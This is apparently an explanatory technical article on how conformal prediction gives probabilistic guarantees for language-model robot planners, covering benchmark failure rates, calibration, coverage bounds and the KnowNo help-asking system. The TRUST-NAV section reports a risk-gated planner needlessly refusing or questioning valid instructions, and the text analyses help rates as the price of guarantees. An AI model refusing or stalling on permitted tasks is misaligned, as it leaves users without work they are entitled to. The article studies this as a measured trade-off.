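# Probabilistic guarantees for path planning with language models: what they certify and what they do not

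## How language models plan paths, and what a guarantee on a plan says

Path planning means finding a route that takes a robot or vehicle to its goal without hitting anything. Wu and Mitra (2024) define a simple version in *Can LLMs plan paths with extra hints from solvers?* A problem consists of a start, a goal and a finite collection of obstacles, and a path is a list of waypoints. The path is correct if it begins at the start, ends at the goal, and the straight line from each waypoint to the next misses every obstacle. An algorithm solves path planning if it finds a correct path whenever one exists and reports that there is none otherwise.

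The best known of these algorithms, A*, dates from 1968. It searches a network of places by repeatedly extending the route with the smallest total of distance covered and estimated distance left. To use such an algorithm, someone has to express the map, the obstacles and the meaning of a "good" route in numbers. Roboticists use large language models mainly because they accept requests in ordinary language, such as a pilot's request to stay well clear of the storms without flying twenty separate legs. A language-model planner is a system in which a large language model proposes or selects a robot's next action, waypoints or whole trajectory (a path with times attached).

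### Four jobs for the model

The most direct way to plan a path with a language model is to have it write the waypoints. *End-to-End LLM Flight Planning* (Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the corner coordinates of the permitted airspace and of each no-fly zone, along with the operator's request, and the model returns a list of coordinates. In one case near Dallas, the operator asked to stay as far as possible from two hazard zones. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote four waypoints: the origin, a point due north of it just inside the top edge of the airspace, a point far to the east, and the destination to the south. A wrong digit means a wrong route, so some designers add a check. In *EFLUX* (2026), a planner for robots moving in formation, a fixed program tests each waypoint list, rejects those that break a constraint, and returns the violations to the model for another try.

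A model can also choose the next action from a list. For each possible move, *3P-LLM* (Latif, 2024) multiplies the probability that the move fits the instruction by the probability that the robot can carry it out from its current position, then picks the move with the highest product. In *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (2026), which covers boats and underwater vehicles, the model picks a sequence of manoeuvres and an optimiser works out how long each should last. The optimiser sets only the durations, so it cannot correct a wrong sequence. When the list is short, the model can assign a probability to every option, and conformal prediction, the method behind most guarantees on such planners, can use those probabilities.

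In the third job, the model turns the instruction into a formal requirement, and a conventional planner finds a route that meets it. The requirement can be written, for example, in linear temporal logic, a language for requirements over time such as "always avoid A" or "visit B before C". LLMAP, a route planner that *CRAFT* (2026) uses as a baseline, takes a simpler approach. The model extracts the kinds of stops and their order from a free-text request, and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds the roads. The route is then correct for the requirement the model wrote, which helps only if that requirement is what the user meant.

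Finally, the model can give hints to a search algorithm. In *LLM-Aided A\* Search in Non-Geometric Network Graphs* (2026), the model suggests waypoints and A* looks near them first. Plain A* examined 76.4 places on average, compared with 55.7 or 39.5 with hints, depending on the prompt. When the hints pointed the wrong way, the search took longer but still found a near-optimal path.

The effect of a mistake depends a great deal on the language model's job. A bad hint wastes computing time, and a bad translation produces a valid route to the wrong place. If the model outputs a bad waypoint or action, the robot carries it out unless a later step catches the error.

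### How often they fail

Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, tested several planners on one simulated flat of 12 by 8 metres. Their benchmark, TRUST-NAV, has 206 instructions. Of these, 34 name one target and 61 name two to six. A robot should not simply carry out the other 111, because 41 are ambiguous ("go to the chair"), 40 name an object that is not there, and 30 contradict the map, for example by asking for the refrigerator in the bedroom. A plan counts as right only if its list of objects matches the reference list exactly. All the language-model planners ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. One had only a text description of the flat, one could query the map with software tools, and one had the same tools behind a "risk gate", which scores each instruction for possible problems before planning starts.

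| Planner | One target: right plan (%) | Several targets: right plan (%) | Ambiguous: asked (%) | Missing object: refused (%) | Contradiction: refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest matching object, no language model | 35.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 13.3 |
| Hand-written rules, no language model | 58.8 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 13.3 |
| Language model alone | 97.1 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 67.5 | 86.7 |
| Language model with map tools | 100.0 | 65.6 | 58.5 | 92.5 | 86.7 |
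| Language model with tools and risk gate | 91.2 | 42.6 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 96.7 |

Every planner does much worse with several targets than with one. Sobczak and colleagues attribute the gated planner's low score to caution, but by their percentages, caution accounts for only about half of its failures. The gated planner executed 44 of the 61 valid multi-target instructions and got 26 right, so 17 of its failures were needless refusals or questions and 18 were wrong plans it executed. The model without tools or gate executed 57 and got 49 right. This suggests that the gate is good at spotting bad instructions but does little to improve the plans that pass it.

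In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models on general planning, using 93 problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation for actions and goals. The two best models, GPT-o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, solved 63.4%, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved 97.85%. On the domain closest to path planning, in which robots tidy objects on a grid, no model solved more than one problem in 19.

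That gap has since closed. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new and much harder tasks and checked every plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when all meaningful names were replaced by random strings. GPT-3.5 had solved none. However, a language model can still return an invalid plan that looks like any other, whereas a classical planner that runs out of time returns nothing. The validation program excluded such invalid plans from the count of 245.

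Language models still handle geometry unevenly. In the flight-planning tests of Tabrizian and colleagues, which placed two, four or seven no-fly zones around Dallas and Fort Worth, unaided o4-mini produced valid routes in 84.4% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 83.6%, o3-mini in 79.6% and GPT-5.4 in 37.3%. Adding a memory of past plans and a reviewing agent raised the best of them to 93.8%. A* produced a valid route every time but passed closer to the hazards, with an average clearance of 1.9 km, compared with 3.9 to 5.0 km for the models.

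Newer models do better on mazes. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solve 82.2 to 98.7% of mazes in a single response, and 96.4 to 100% when they see the board again after at most three moves. With the same feedback, they still fail to solve 13 to 19% of levels in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Of 140 failed attempts, 131 ended with a push that no later move could undo. A robot can also make mistakes that, unlike a wrong turn in a maze, cannot be undone.

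In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra follow spoken-style directions through 100 simulated indoor journeys using camera images. It succeeded in 75.7% of them at medium reasoning effort and 81.3% at the highest. Both rates were higher than those of every earlier system in the comparison, though many of those systems were tested on a larger set of journeys.

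Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs plan paths in the real world?*, asked GPT-4, Gemini and Mistral for six real routes in and around Virginia and found errors in all of them, including gaps of many miles between one road and the next. Failure rates have fallen greatly since then, but they still range from almost zero to more than half, depending on the model, the task and the amount of feedback. A rate measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to another, and anyone relying on a rate needs to know the conditions under which it was measured.

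### Two kinds of guarantee

A scenario consists of an environment, an instruction and the goal the user has in mind. The definition includes the goal because the same instruction can have different goals. In a flat with three chairs, "go to the chair" gives a different scenario for each chair the user might mean. Scenarios come from a source, such as one hospital's errands or one city's winter deliveries, and the scenario distribution is the probability distribution of scenarios from that source. Nobody knows this distribution, so people have to work from a sample of past cases and assume that later cases will come from the same source.

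A probabilistic guarantee bounds how often the planner fails over that distribution. If X is the next scenario, then P(the planner fails on X) ≤ α, where α, the error level, is the failure probability the user accepts. A worst-case guarantee starts from a model of the world, such as a list of obstacles and a limit on how far the robot can stray from its track. It holds for every case the model allows, however rare, so it needs neither α nor a distribution. Search algorithms give worst-case guarantees, and so do shields, which are components that replace any proposed action that could lead to a violation of a formal rule. For example, the perfect score of A* in the flight tests holds for any arrangement of fixed no-fly zones, but it does not cover other aircraft or an empty battery, because neither is in the model.

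### "Safe with probability 0.9"

A supplier's claim that "the plan is safe with probability 0.9" has no definite meaning on its own. A buyer would have to ask which event "safe" refers to, what the probability ranges over, with what confidence the supplier knows the number, under which assumptions it holds, and who acts when the planner abstains.

The studies above count different events as success. Sobczak and colleagues require an exact match with a reference list. Tabrizian and colleagues require a route that joins the right endpoints, stays inside the airspace and crosses no forbidden zone. Dai and colleagues require the robot to stop less than three metres from the goal, so a robot that scraped along a wall on the way would still pass. Conformal prediction usually concerns whether a set of options contains the correct one, and the set can contain it even when the robot picks a different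 option.

A success probability of 0.9 could mean that the planner always succeeds in nine scenarios out of ten and always fails in the tenth. Because language models choose their answers partly at random, it could also mean that the planner succeeds nine times out of ten in every scenario. Retrying helps only in the second case. Real planners show a mix of the two. Dai and colleagues ran the same 100 journeys six times and found that 62 always succeeded, 8 always failed, and 30 succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

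A measured success rate comes from a limited number of trials, so a careful claim states both a bound on the failure rate and the confidence in that bound. *Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 runs of GPT-5 on a grid map with some unknown cells, of which 93 succeeded. The 95% confidence interval is 86.1% to 97.1%, so the true success rate could be 90% or lower. On each of three fully known maps, the model succeeded in all 100 runs, but the interval still extends down to 96.4%, or about one failure in 28 runs. These intervals apply only to repeated runs on the same map and don't show how often the model would succeed on a different one.

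Most of the assumptions require the scenarios in use to match those the guarantee was derived from. TRUST-NAV uses one flat, an accurate map and a robot that always starts beside the front door. Its guarantee applies to a second flat only if there is reason to think the two flats are alike, and to a physical robot only if the cameras and motors work as they do in the simulation. A mismatch is called a distribution shift, and it can invalidate the guarantee without any visible sign.

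A planner that always abstains, handing every decision to a human, never proposes an unsafe plan, so it trivially meets the supplier's guarantee, even if 0.9 is replaced with 1.0. The bound therefore means little without the help rate, the share of steps or missions in which the planner hands the choice to a human or another system. It also matters whether the helper is right and can answer in time, since a car at motorway speed cannot wait as a kitchen robot can.

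### The narrow bridge

Even a sentence with all five answers filled in can hide something. Imagine a delivery robot that handles every trip perfectly except those that cross a narrow bridge, where it always drives off the edge. Narrow bridges occur in 5% of scenarios. Its overall failure probability is

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05,

so the claim "correct in at least 95% of scenarios" is true. Out of 1,000 typical trips, 950 go well. For a customer who lives across a narrow bridge the success rate is zero, and it will be zero tomorrow too.

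Testing ten times as many trips would estimate the 5% failure rate more precisely, but it would not help that customer, whose robot would still end up in the river. The bound also holds only while the mix of trips stays the same. If roadworks close the wide crossing and narrow bridges rise to 20% of scenarios, the failure rate rises to 20% even though the robot has not changed. A separate bound for narrow-bridge trips would expose the problem, but someone must first identify those trips as a category and then collect enough of them to test.

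Real results can be almost as clear-cut as this example. Han and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved an easy grid map in 80 of 100 runs and two harder maps in none. The pooled success rate is about 27%, which doesn't describe the model's performance on any of the three maps.

A worst-case guarantee would hold regardless of how often the robot crosses a bridge. Suppose the robot is 60 cm wide, strays at most 10 cm to either side of its track, and enters only bridges at least 80 cm wide. If its track follows the centre line, it stays on every bridge it enters, whether bridges make up 5% of its trips or all of them. The guarantee depends on the 10 cm limit, so it does not cover a gust of wind that pushes the robot 15 cm sideways.

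## How conformal prediction turns past cases into a probability bound

Conformal prediction uses past cases with known correct answers to produce a set of options that contains the correct one for a new case with a chosen probability. The guarantee for the 60 cm robot relies instead on a three-number model of the world. Nobody has such a model of what people mean by "put the bowl in the microwave", or of when a language model will misread them. Vovk, Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, the version most common in robotics. It is called "split" because developers build the model with one part of the data and keep another part for calibration.

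The method needs the planner's confidence in each option. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth, E, for "an option not listed here". The model is then asked which option is correct, and the probability it gives to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. The paper uses letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends strongly on its length. Option E ensures that every scenario has a correct answer on the list.

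### The procedure

1. Collect N past scenarios and have a person mark the correct option in each. This is the calibration set.
2. For each of these scenarios, compute the nonconformity score, which is one minus the model's confidence in the correct option. A high score means that the model gave the correct answer little confidence.
3. Choose an error level α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
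4. In a new scenario, compute one minus the confidence for every option, and keep each option for which the result is at most q. The options that remain form the prediction set.

In a toy case with nine calibration scenarios and α = 0.2, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. Suppose the model's confidence in the correct option was 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.74, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.08. The scores are then 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.26, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.92, and the eighth smallest is 0.65. In new scenarios, the planner therefore keeps every option to which the model assigns a confidence of at least 0.35.

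Now someone asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter. The model gives 0.52 to the plastic bowl, 0.38 to the metal one and 0.10 to everything else combined. Both bowls pass the threshold, so the prediction set contains both. If the model had given 0.90 to the plastic bowl, the set would have contained only that bowl.

### Why the set usually contains the correct option

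The claim is that

P(the prediction set contains the correct option) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof uses the score of the correct option in the new scenario, which exists even though the planner doesn't know which option is correct. By step 4, the set contains the correct option exactly when this score is at most q, the k-th smallest of the N calibration scores.

Add the new score to the N old ones and sort all N + 1 of them, assuming for now that no two are equal. The new score lies below q exactly when fewer than k old scores lie below it, which means that it ranks k-th or lower in the combined list. If the new score is equally likely to take each rank from 1 to N + 1, the probability of this is

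k/(N + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

because k is at least (N + 1)(1 − α). That is the whole proof. In the toy case, the new score has ten possible ranks, and eight of them put the correct option in the set, so coverage is exactly 80%.

The proof assumes only that the newest score is equally likely to have any rank. This holds when the N + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives two common sources of exchangeable data. One is independent draws from a single distribution. The other is draws without replacement from a fixed collection, as when a hospital shuffles last year's log of errands and takes 401 of them. Those draws are not independent, because each one changes what remains in the log, but every order is equally likely.

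Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* that ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Without ties, the coverage is exactly k/(N + 1), which exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(N + 1). For 400 calibration cases and α = 0.15, k is 341 and the coverage is 341/401, or 85.04%. The sets are therefore hardly larger than this way of scoring requires.

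The proof requires the N + 1 in the formula for k. A developer who wanted 85% coverage might take the 340th of 400 scores, since 340 is 85% of 400. The coverage would then be 340/401, or 84.8%, slightly too low. In the toy case, using N instead of N + 1 still gives the correct k, ⌈9 × 0.8⌉ = 8, but only because of rounding.

### How calibration can go wrong

The scores are exchangeable only if the same fixed function produces all of them. If a developer adjusts the prompt until the model does well on the 400 calibration scenarios, the model will probably do better on those scenarios than on new ones. The calibration scores will then be too low, the threshold will be too strict, and the sets will miss the correct option more often than promised. Trying two prompts and keeping the one with fewer errors on the calibration set causes a milder form of the same problem. In their textbook, Angelopoulos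 and colleagues ask readers to explain why the guarantee no longer holds after such a choice. A developer can avoid the problem by tuning the prompt on separate scenarios before calibrating.

The proof also no longer holds if the model changes after calibration, because the old scores and the new one then come from different functions. This matters for planners that call a commercial language model over the internet, since the provider may update it. The developer would then have to score the 400 scenarios again with the new version, but could keep the labels if the list of options has not changed.

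Calibration can change which states a robot encounters. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, study a robot that switches from its ordinary controller to a cautious one when a learned estimate of safety gets too low. Their nonconformity score is how much the estimate overstates the true safety margin. They collect calibration states with a simple switching rule, compute a correction from the scores, and build it into the rule. The robot then switches at different moments and may visit different states, so the calibration states may no longer be exchangeable with the new ones. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this and calibrate again, on complete runs under the final rule.

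### What a bad model costs

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. The confidences could be badly inflated, or unrelated to the task, and the new score would still be equally likely to take any rank. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, consider scores that are random noise. Coverage still holds, but the set is a random sample of the options, large enough to include the correct one at the required rate. With five options and α = 0.15, each option would pass about 85% of the time, so the set would contain about 4.25 options on average.

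Inflated confidence is a more realistic problem. Suppose that in 80 of the 400 calibration cases the model puts nearly all its confidence on a wrong option and gives the correct one 0.02. The 80 highest scores are then all 0.98. The 341st smallest score is among them, so the planner must keep every option with a confidence of at least 0.02. Even when the model gives the correct option 0.9, another option with 0.05 stays in the set.

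Suppose a good model gives the correct option a confidence of at least 0.8 in 360 of the 400 cases. The threshold is then at most 0.2, so an option needs a confidence of at least 0.8 to pass. Since the confidences add up to 1, no more than one option can pass. If the model spreads its confidence so widely that no option passes, the set is empty. An empty set counts as a miss because it does not contain the correct option, but the planner can detect that something is wrong.

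All these planners have 85% coverage, so coverage can't be used to compare them. The size of their prediction sets is more informative. Ren and colleagues note that if the model's confidences equal the true probabilities, the procedure gives the smallest average set size of any method with the same coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the score used in this procedure tends to produce sets that cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often, so the average size can be small even when coverage is poor for a particular kind of scenario.

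### One calibration set, used many times

The probability in the proof accounts for chance in both which scenarios end up in the calibration set and which scenario comes next. The guarantee is therefore marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. In practice, they collect one set, compute one threshold and use it for every later scenario. Ren and colleagues point out that the marginal guarantee, taken literally, would require a fresh calibration set for each new scenario.

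Once the developers have computed the threshold, its coverage is fixed but unknown. Coverage is the share of all future scenarios in which the correct option would pass. If the calibration scenarios happened to be easy, the scores are low, the threshold is strict, and the coverage could be 81% when the developers wanted 85%. Tabbara and colleagues therefore say of their own robots that 1 − α is not a lower bound on coverage for one given calibration set.

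The size of this error follows a known pattern. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that split conformal prediction (the older name is "inductive") already provides a calibration-conditional guarantee, which applies to the one calibration set actually collected and holds with a stated confidence.

To see where it comes from, replace each calibration score by the share of all scenarios whose score is no higher. If the scenarios are independent draws and the scores are continuous, the replaced values are N independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage of the threshold is the k-th smallest of them. That number follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

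coverage ~ Beta(k, N + 1 − k).

The formula does not depend on the model, the task or the distribution of scenarios. The k-th smallest of N independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is at most p exactly when at least k of them are at most p, so the probability that coverage is p or less equals the probability of at least k heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

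For N = 400 and α = 0.15, the threshold is the 341st score and coverage follows Beta(341, 60), which has mean 0.850, standard deviation 0.018 and a 1% quantile near 0.81. If a hundred teams each collected their own 400 scenarios from the same source, on average about 48 would get a planner with coverage below 85%, and one would get a planner with coverage below about 81%. No team could tell from its own calibration set whether its planner's coverage was below either level.

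Coverage is more likely to fall well below the target when the calibration set is small. In *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) give an example with 30 calibration cases and a 90% target. The threshold is the 28th smallest score, and coverage follows a Beta(28, 3) distribution. This leaves a 15% chance of coverage below 85% and about a 4% chance of coverage below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which usually gives coverage between 88% and 92% for the same target.

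### Tightening the error level

A developer who wants 99% confidence that the one calibration set collected will give at least 85% coverage has to calibrate with an α below 0.15. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) sets the threshold at the lowest calibration score for which the probability of coverage falling below the target, calculated from the Beta distribution, is no higher than the developer accepts. With 400 cases, that probability is about 1.3% at the 356th-lowest score, which is over the 1% limit, and about 0.9% at the 357th, which becomes the threshold. A new case then misses at 44 of its 401 possible ranks, so α is 44/401, or roughly 0.11.

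Ren and colleagues tighten their error level in this way, also with 400 cases and 99% confidence. The average coverage rises to 357/401, or 89%, but the looser threshold also lets more options into the sets. The extra four percentage points are a safety margin against an unlucky calibration set. Because the spread of the Beta distribution falls with the square root of N, halving this margin takes about four times as many labelled scenarios.

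Even a correctly tightened error level does not ensure 85% coverage over the next hundred scenarios, because chance can also lower coverage in that sample. Zwart also calibrates for a stricter target, 90% coverage over the next 100 cases with 90% confidence, and tests the result with a million simulated calibration sets of each size.

| Calibration cases | Ordinary threshold: runs that miss the target (%) | Tightened α | Threshold from tightened α: runs that miss the target (%) |
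|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.6 | 0.039 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 40.8 | 0.059 | 9.6 |
| 200 | 41.3 | 0.065 | 9.7 |
| 300 | 41.4 | 0.066 | 9.7 |
| 500 | 41.5 | 0.068 | 9.5 |

With the ordinary threshold, about four runs in ten miss the target, however many calibration cases there are. Tightening α brings this below one in ten. With only 50 cases, the tightened threshold is stricter than necessary, because it has to be one of the 50 scores and the next lower score would miss the target too often. Beyond 200 cases, the tightened α hardly changes. By then most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 new cases, and adding calibration cases can't remove it.

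Calibration-conditional guarantees also need a stronger assumption than marginal ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues require independent draws and warn that exchangeability alone is not enough. Suppose, as an extreme example, that a hospital has only 401 errands in total, shuffles them, calibrates on 400 and uses the planner on the last one. The errands are exchangeable, so the marginal guarantee of 85% holds. But the 400 calibration errands determine which errand is left, and therefore whether its prediction set contains the correct option. Coverage given the calibration set is 100% with probability 341/401 and zero with probability 60/401, a very different distribution from Beta(341, 60).

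This example contradicts Zwart's derivation of the Beta distribution from exchangeability alone. However, Ramos and colleagues cite a proof by Marques that the long-run share of covered cases does follow the Beta distribution if the calibration cases and an infinite stream of new cases are exchangeable. The stronger assumption therefore matters most when the planner will face only a few scenarios, or when the scenarios come from a small, closed collection.

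### The smallest error that N cases can certify

If α is smaller than 1/(N + 1), the formula gives k = N + 1, but there are only N scores. By convention, the threshold is then infinite, so every option passes. The guarantee holds trivially, because a set of all the options always contains the correct one. With N = 400, this happens when α is below 1/401, or about 0.25%. A planner that asks a person whenever more than one option remains would then have to ask every time.

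Just above the limit, the threshold is the highest of the 400 scores, so a single calibration case can set it. If the model gave the correct option a confidence of only 0.001 in one calibration case, the planner has to keep every option with at least that confidence, which is likely to be nearly all of them in most scenarios.

The limit is higher for a calibration-conditional guarantee. Even with the highest score as the threshold, coverage falls short of 1 − α if none of the calibration cases came from the hardest α share of scenarios. For independent draws, this happens with probability (1 − α)^N. To keep that probability below δ, the error level must satisfy

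α > 1 − δ^(1/N),

as Zwart shows. With N = 400 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 1.1%. A developer who wants 99% confidence therefore cannot certify an error of 1% with 400 cases, although the marginal guarantee would allow it.

Very small error levels require a lot of labelling, because a person has to mark the correct option in every calibration case. An error level of one in a thousand requires at least 999 cases for the marginal guarantee and 4,603 for 99% confidence. One in a million requires about 1 million and 4.6 million cases respectively. At these minimums, the threshold still depends on the single worst case, so a developer who wanted reasonably small sets might need several times as many.

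### What the bound covers

The proof bounds the probability that the set omits the correct option, meaning the one that the people who labelled the calibration cases would have marked. If they consistently overlooked that a metal bowl doesn't belong in a microwave, the planner's sets could include their wrong answers 85% of the time.

The choice of calibration cases also determines which event the probability refers to. Feldman and colleagues calibrate a drone's warning system on the states in which earlier flights went wrong, using the distance to the nearest earlier failure as the score. This guarantees that the system raises the alarm in at least a fraction 1 − α of the flights that go wrong. Because the calibration uses no successful flights, the guarantee can hold whether the drone fails in half its flights or in 1% of them.

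For a planner with labelled options, coverage does not determine what the robot does. If the planner computes the prediction set but then executes the option with the highest confidence, it fails as often as the language model alone would. That failure rate could be 5% or 50% with the same 85% coverage. To derive a guarantee of task completion from coverage, Ren and colleagues must also assume that a person picks the correct option whenever a set with several options contains it.

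Sets with a single option can be wrong more than 15% of the time even when 85% of all sets contain the correct option. Suppose the set contains the correct option in 850 of 1,000 scenarios, and 400 of the sets have just one option. All 150 misses could be among those 400, so that the robot is wrong in 37.5% of the scenarios where it appears certain, or they could all be among the other 600, so that the single options are always right. Zwart shows that, for problems with two possible answers, coverage determines neither how often a rule commits to a single answer nor how often that answer is wrong. Zwart therefore counts both on a second labelled sample, which is not used to choose the threshold, and computes a Clopper-Pearson bound from each count.

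## Asking for help when more than one action remains plausible

A prediction set can contain two bowls, but the robot has to pick up one of them. KnowNo (from "know when you don't know"), a system by Ren and colleagues, leaves that choice to a person. It was the first to apply conformal prediction to planning with language models. In its simplest form, it plans one action per task.

The language model writes four possible actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", then shuffles all five and labels each with a letter. The probability the model gives each letter as the next token (piece of text) determines which options enter the prediction set. If the set has one option, the robot carries it out. If it has several, the robot shows them to a person, who picks the correct one or stops the robot if none is correct.

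### From coverage to success

Assume for now that the person never errs and the robot can carry out any action it is given. If the set contains the correct option and nothing else, the robot does the right thing unaided. If it contains the correct option among others, the person picks it out. The task therefore fails only when the set omits the correct option, and

P(success) = P(the set contains the correct option) ≥ 1 − α.

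The error level α does not distinguish between two failures with very different consequences. If the set contains several options but omits the correct one, the person stops the robot, and at worst the task is left unfinished. If the set contains a single option and it is wrong, the robot acts without asking anyone, for example by putting the metal bowl in the microwave.

People do err, of course. If the person picks wrongly in at most a fraction h of requests, the bound becomes

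P(success) ≥ 1 − α − h × (help rate).

With α = 0.15, a help rate of 0.67 and a person who is wrong one time in ten, the guaranteed success rate falls from 85% to about 78%. The more often a planner asks for help, the more its guarantee depends on the person's answers. Ren and colleagues' experiments don't test the assumption that help is correct, because the person in them always answers faithfully. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) drops this assumption. Its system learns from logs of past missions to predict whether an intervention is likely to be followed by progress, and whether the robot would make progress alone.

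The fifth option, "an option not listed here", covers cases where the model doesn't list the correct action. Suppose the user wants the glass bowl from the cupboard, but the model has listed only the two bowls on the counter. The fifth option is then the correct label, and if it passes the threshold, the person can name the missing action, which takes more work than choosing from a list. Including this option extends the guarantee to actions the model didn't list. The robot must also ask for help when the set contains only the fifth option, since it can't execute "not listed".

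### The experiments of 2023

Ren and colleagues first simulated a robot arm at a table with three blocks and three bowls. They made the instructions vague in three ways: about attributes (calling a bowl a "receptacle"), about numbers ("a few blocks") and about positions ("next to the green bowl", when the user had a particular side in mind). They calibrated on 400 scenarios, which take about an hour and a half in total to label. They ran 200 trials per method in each setting, with a target success rate of 0.85. The model was Google's PaLM 2-L.

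KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. With 200 trials, chance typically moves a measured rate by 2.5 percentage points, so small deviations mean little. The help rate was 18% for vague attributes, 69% for vague positions and 79% for vague numbers. Using the probability of the whole sentence instead of the probability of a letter raised these rates to 32%, 82% and 100%. These increases strongly support the multiple-choice format, particularly for vague numbers, where the options differed most in length.

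One of the competing methods, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their total exceeds a chosen level. Because the model's confidences were not true probabilities, Simple Set missed the target in some settings, and at some success levels it needed up to 24 percentage points more help than KnowNo. Asking the model directly which options might be correct did worst, with a success rate of 35% for vague positions.

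The second single-step experiment used a real mobile robot in an office kitchen. Some requests were clear, some left open which drawer or drink the user meant, and some could be read in an unsafe way. Several options could be acceptable, as when the user asked for "a cola" and would take either Coke or Pepsi. In such cases, calibration used whichever acceptable option the model rated highest, so the guarantee was that the set would contain at least that option. The last two planners in the table were run without the physical robot.

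| Planner | Language model | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | PaLM 2-L | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| Simple Set | PaLM 2-L | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Top option, no help | PaLM 2-L | 0.62 | 0.51 | – | 0 |
| KnowNo | PaLM 2-L, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | – | 1.86 | 0.67 |
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 0.87 | – | 2.50 | 0.86 |

KnowNo's plans succeeded 87% of the time, meeting the 0.85 target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of action, but the arm and gripper carried out a chosen action successfully only about 86% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.87 × 0.86 ≈ 0.75, so execution failures account for nearly the whole gap.

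If planning and execution fail independently, reaching 85% task success through a stricter α would require correct plans in 0.85/0.86, or 98.8%, of scenarios. This target is barely achievable, because 400 calibration cases can certify an error rate no lower than about 1.1% at 99% confidence. The threshold would have to be so loose that the robot would ask for help almost every time.

Two later systems include execution in the calibration instead. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), the robot's motion controller proposes ten movements. A learned simulator predicts the result of each, one model describes the results in words, and another assigns probabilities to the descriptions and to "none of the above". If only "none of the above" passes the threshold, the robot asks a person to correct its movement physically. The guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what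 the movements would do. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses complete runs of the task to calibrate the threshold for asking for help, so a dropped bowl counts as a failure, as does a wrong choice.

### Help rate as the price of the guarantee

GPT-3.5 was poorly suited to the multiple-choice format because it favoured the letters D and E and avoided A and B, whatever the options were. The planner still met the target with a success rate of 0.87, but its help rate was 0.86, compared with 0.67 for PaLM 2-L. The success rates alone would make the two models look equally good, since a planner can meet the target with any model by asking for help every time.

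KnowNo succeeded in 25 more scenarios per 100 than the planner in the "no help" row. It never does worse than the top option on the same scenario, because every non-empty set includes the top option and a faithful person would pick it if it were right. The extra successes must therefore come from requests in which the person overruled the model. If both planners faced similar scenarios, about 42 of the 67 requests made no difference to the outcome. Many of those requests were still reasonable, since the robot could not have determined that its guess was right.

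Ambiguous instructions can also cause high help rates. In another experiment, with two robot arms, Ren and colleagues made every instruction ambiguous, so a planner that rarely asked for help would have had to guess. KnowNo reached 84% plan success with a 92% help rate.

A single score that combines success and help still depends on how the two are weighted. *PACT* (2026), which studies robots that assist people over many steps, divides accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. If each request in the kitchen results counts as one question, KnowNo scores 0.87/1.67 = 0.52 and the planner that never asks scores 0.62. A planner that always asks and always gets the right answer scores 0.50. By this measure, never asking was the best choice in that kitchen. The ranking depends on how heavily the formula penalizes questions, and a user who worries about fires would penalize them much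 less.

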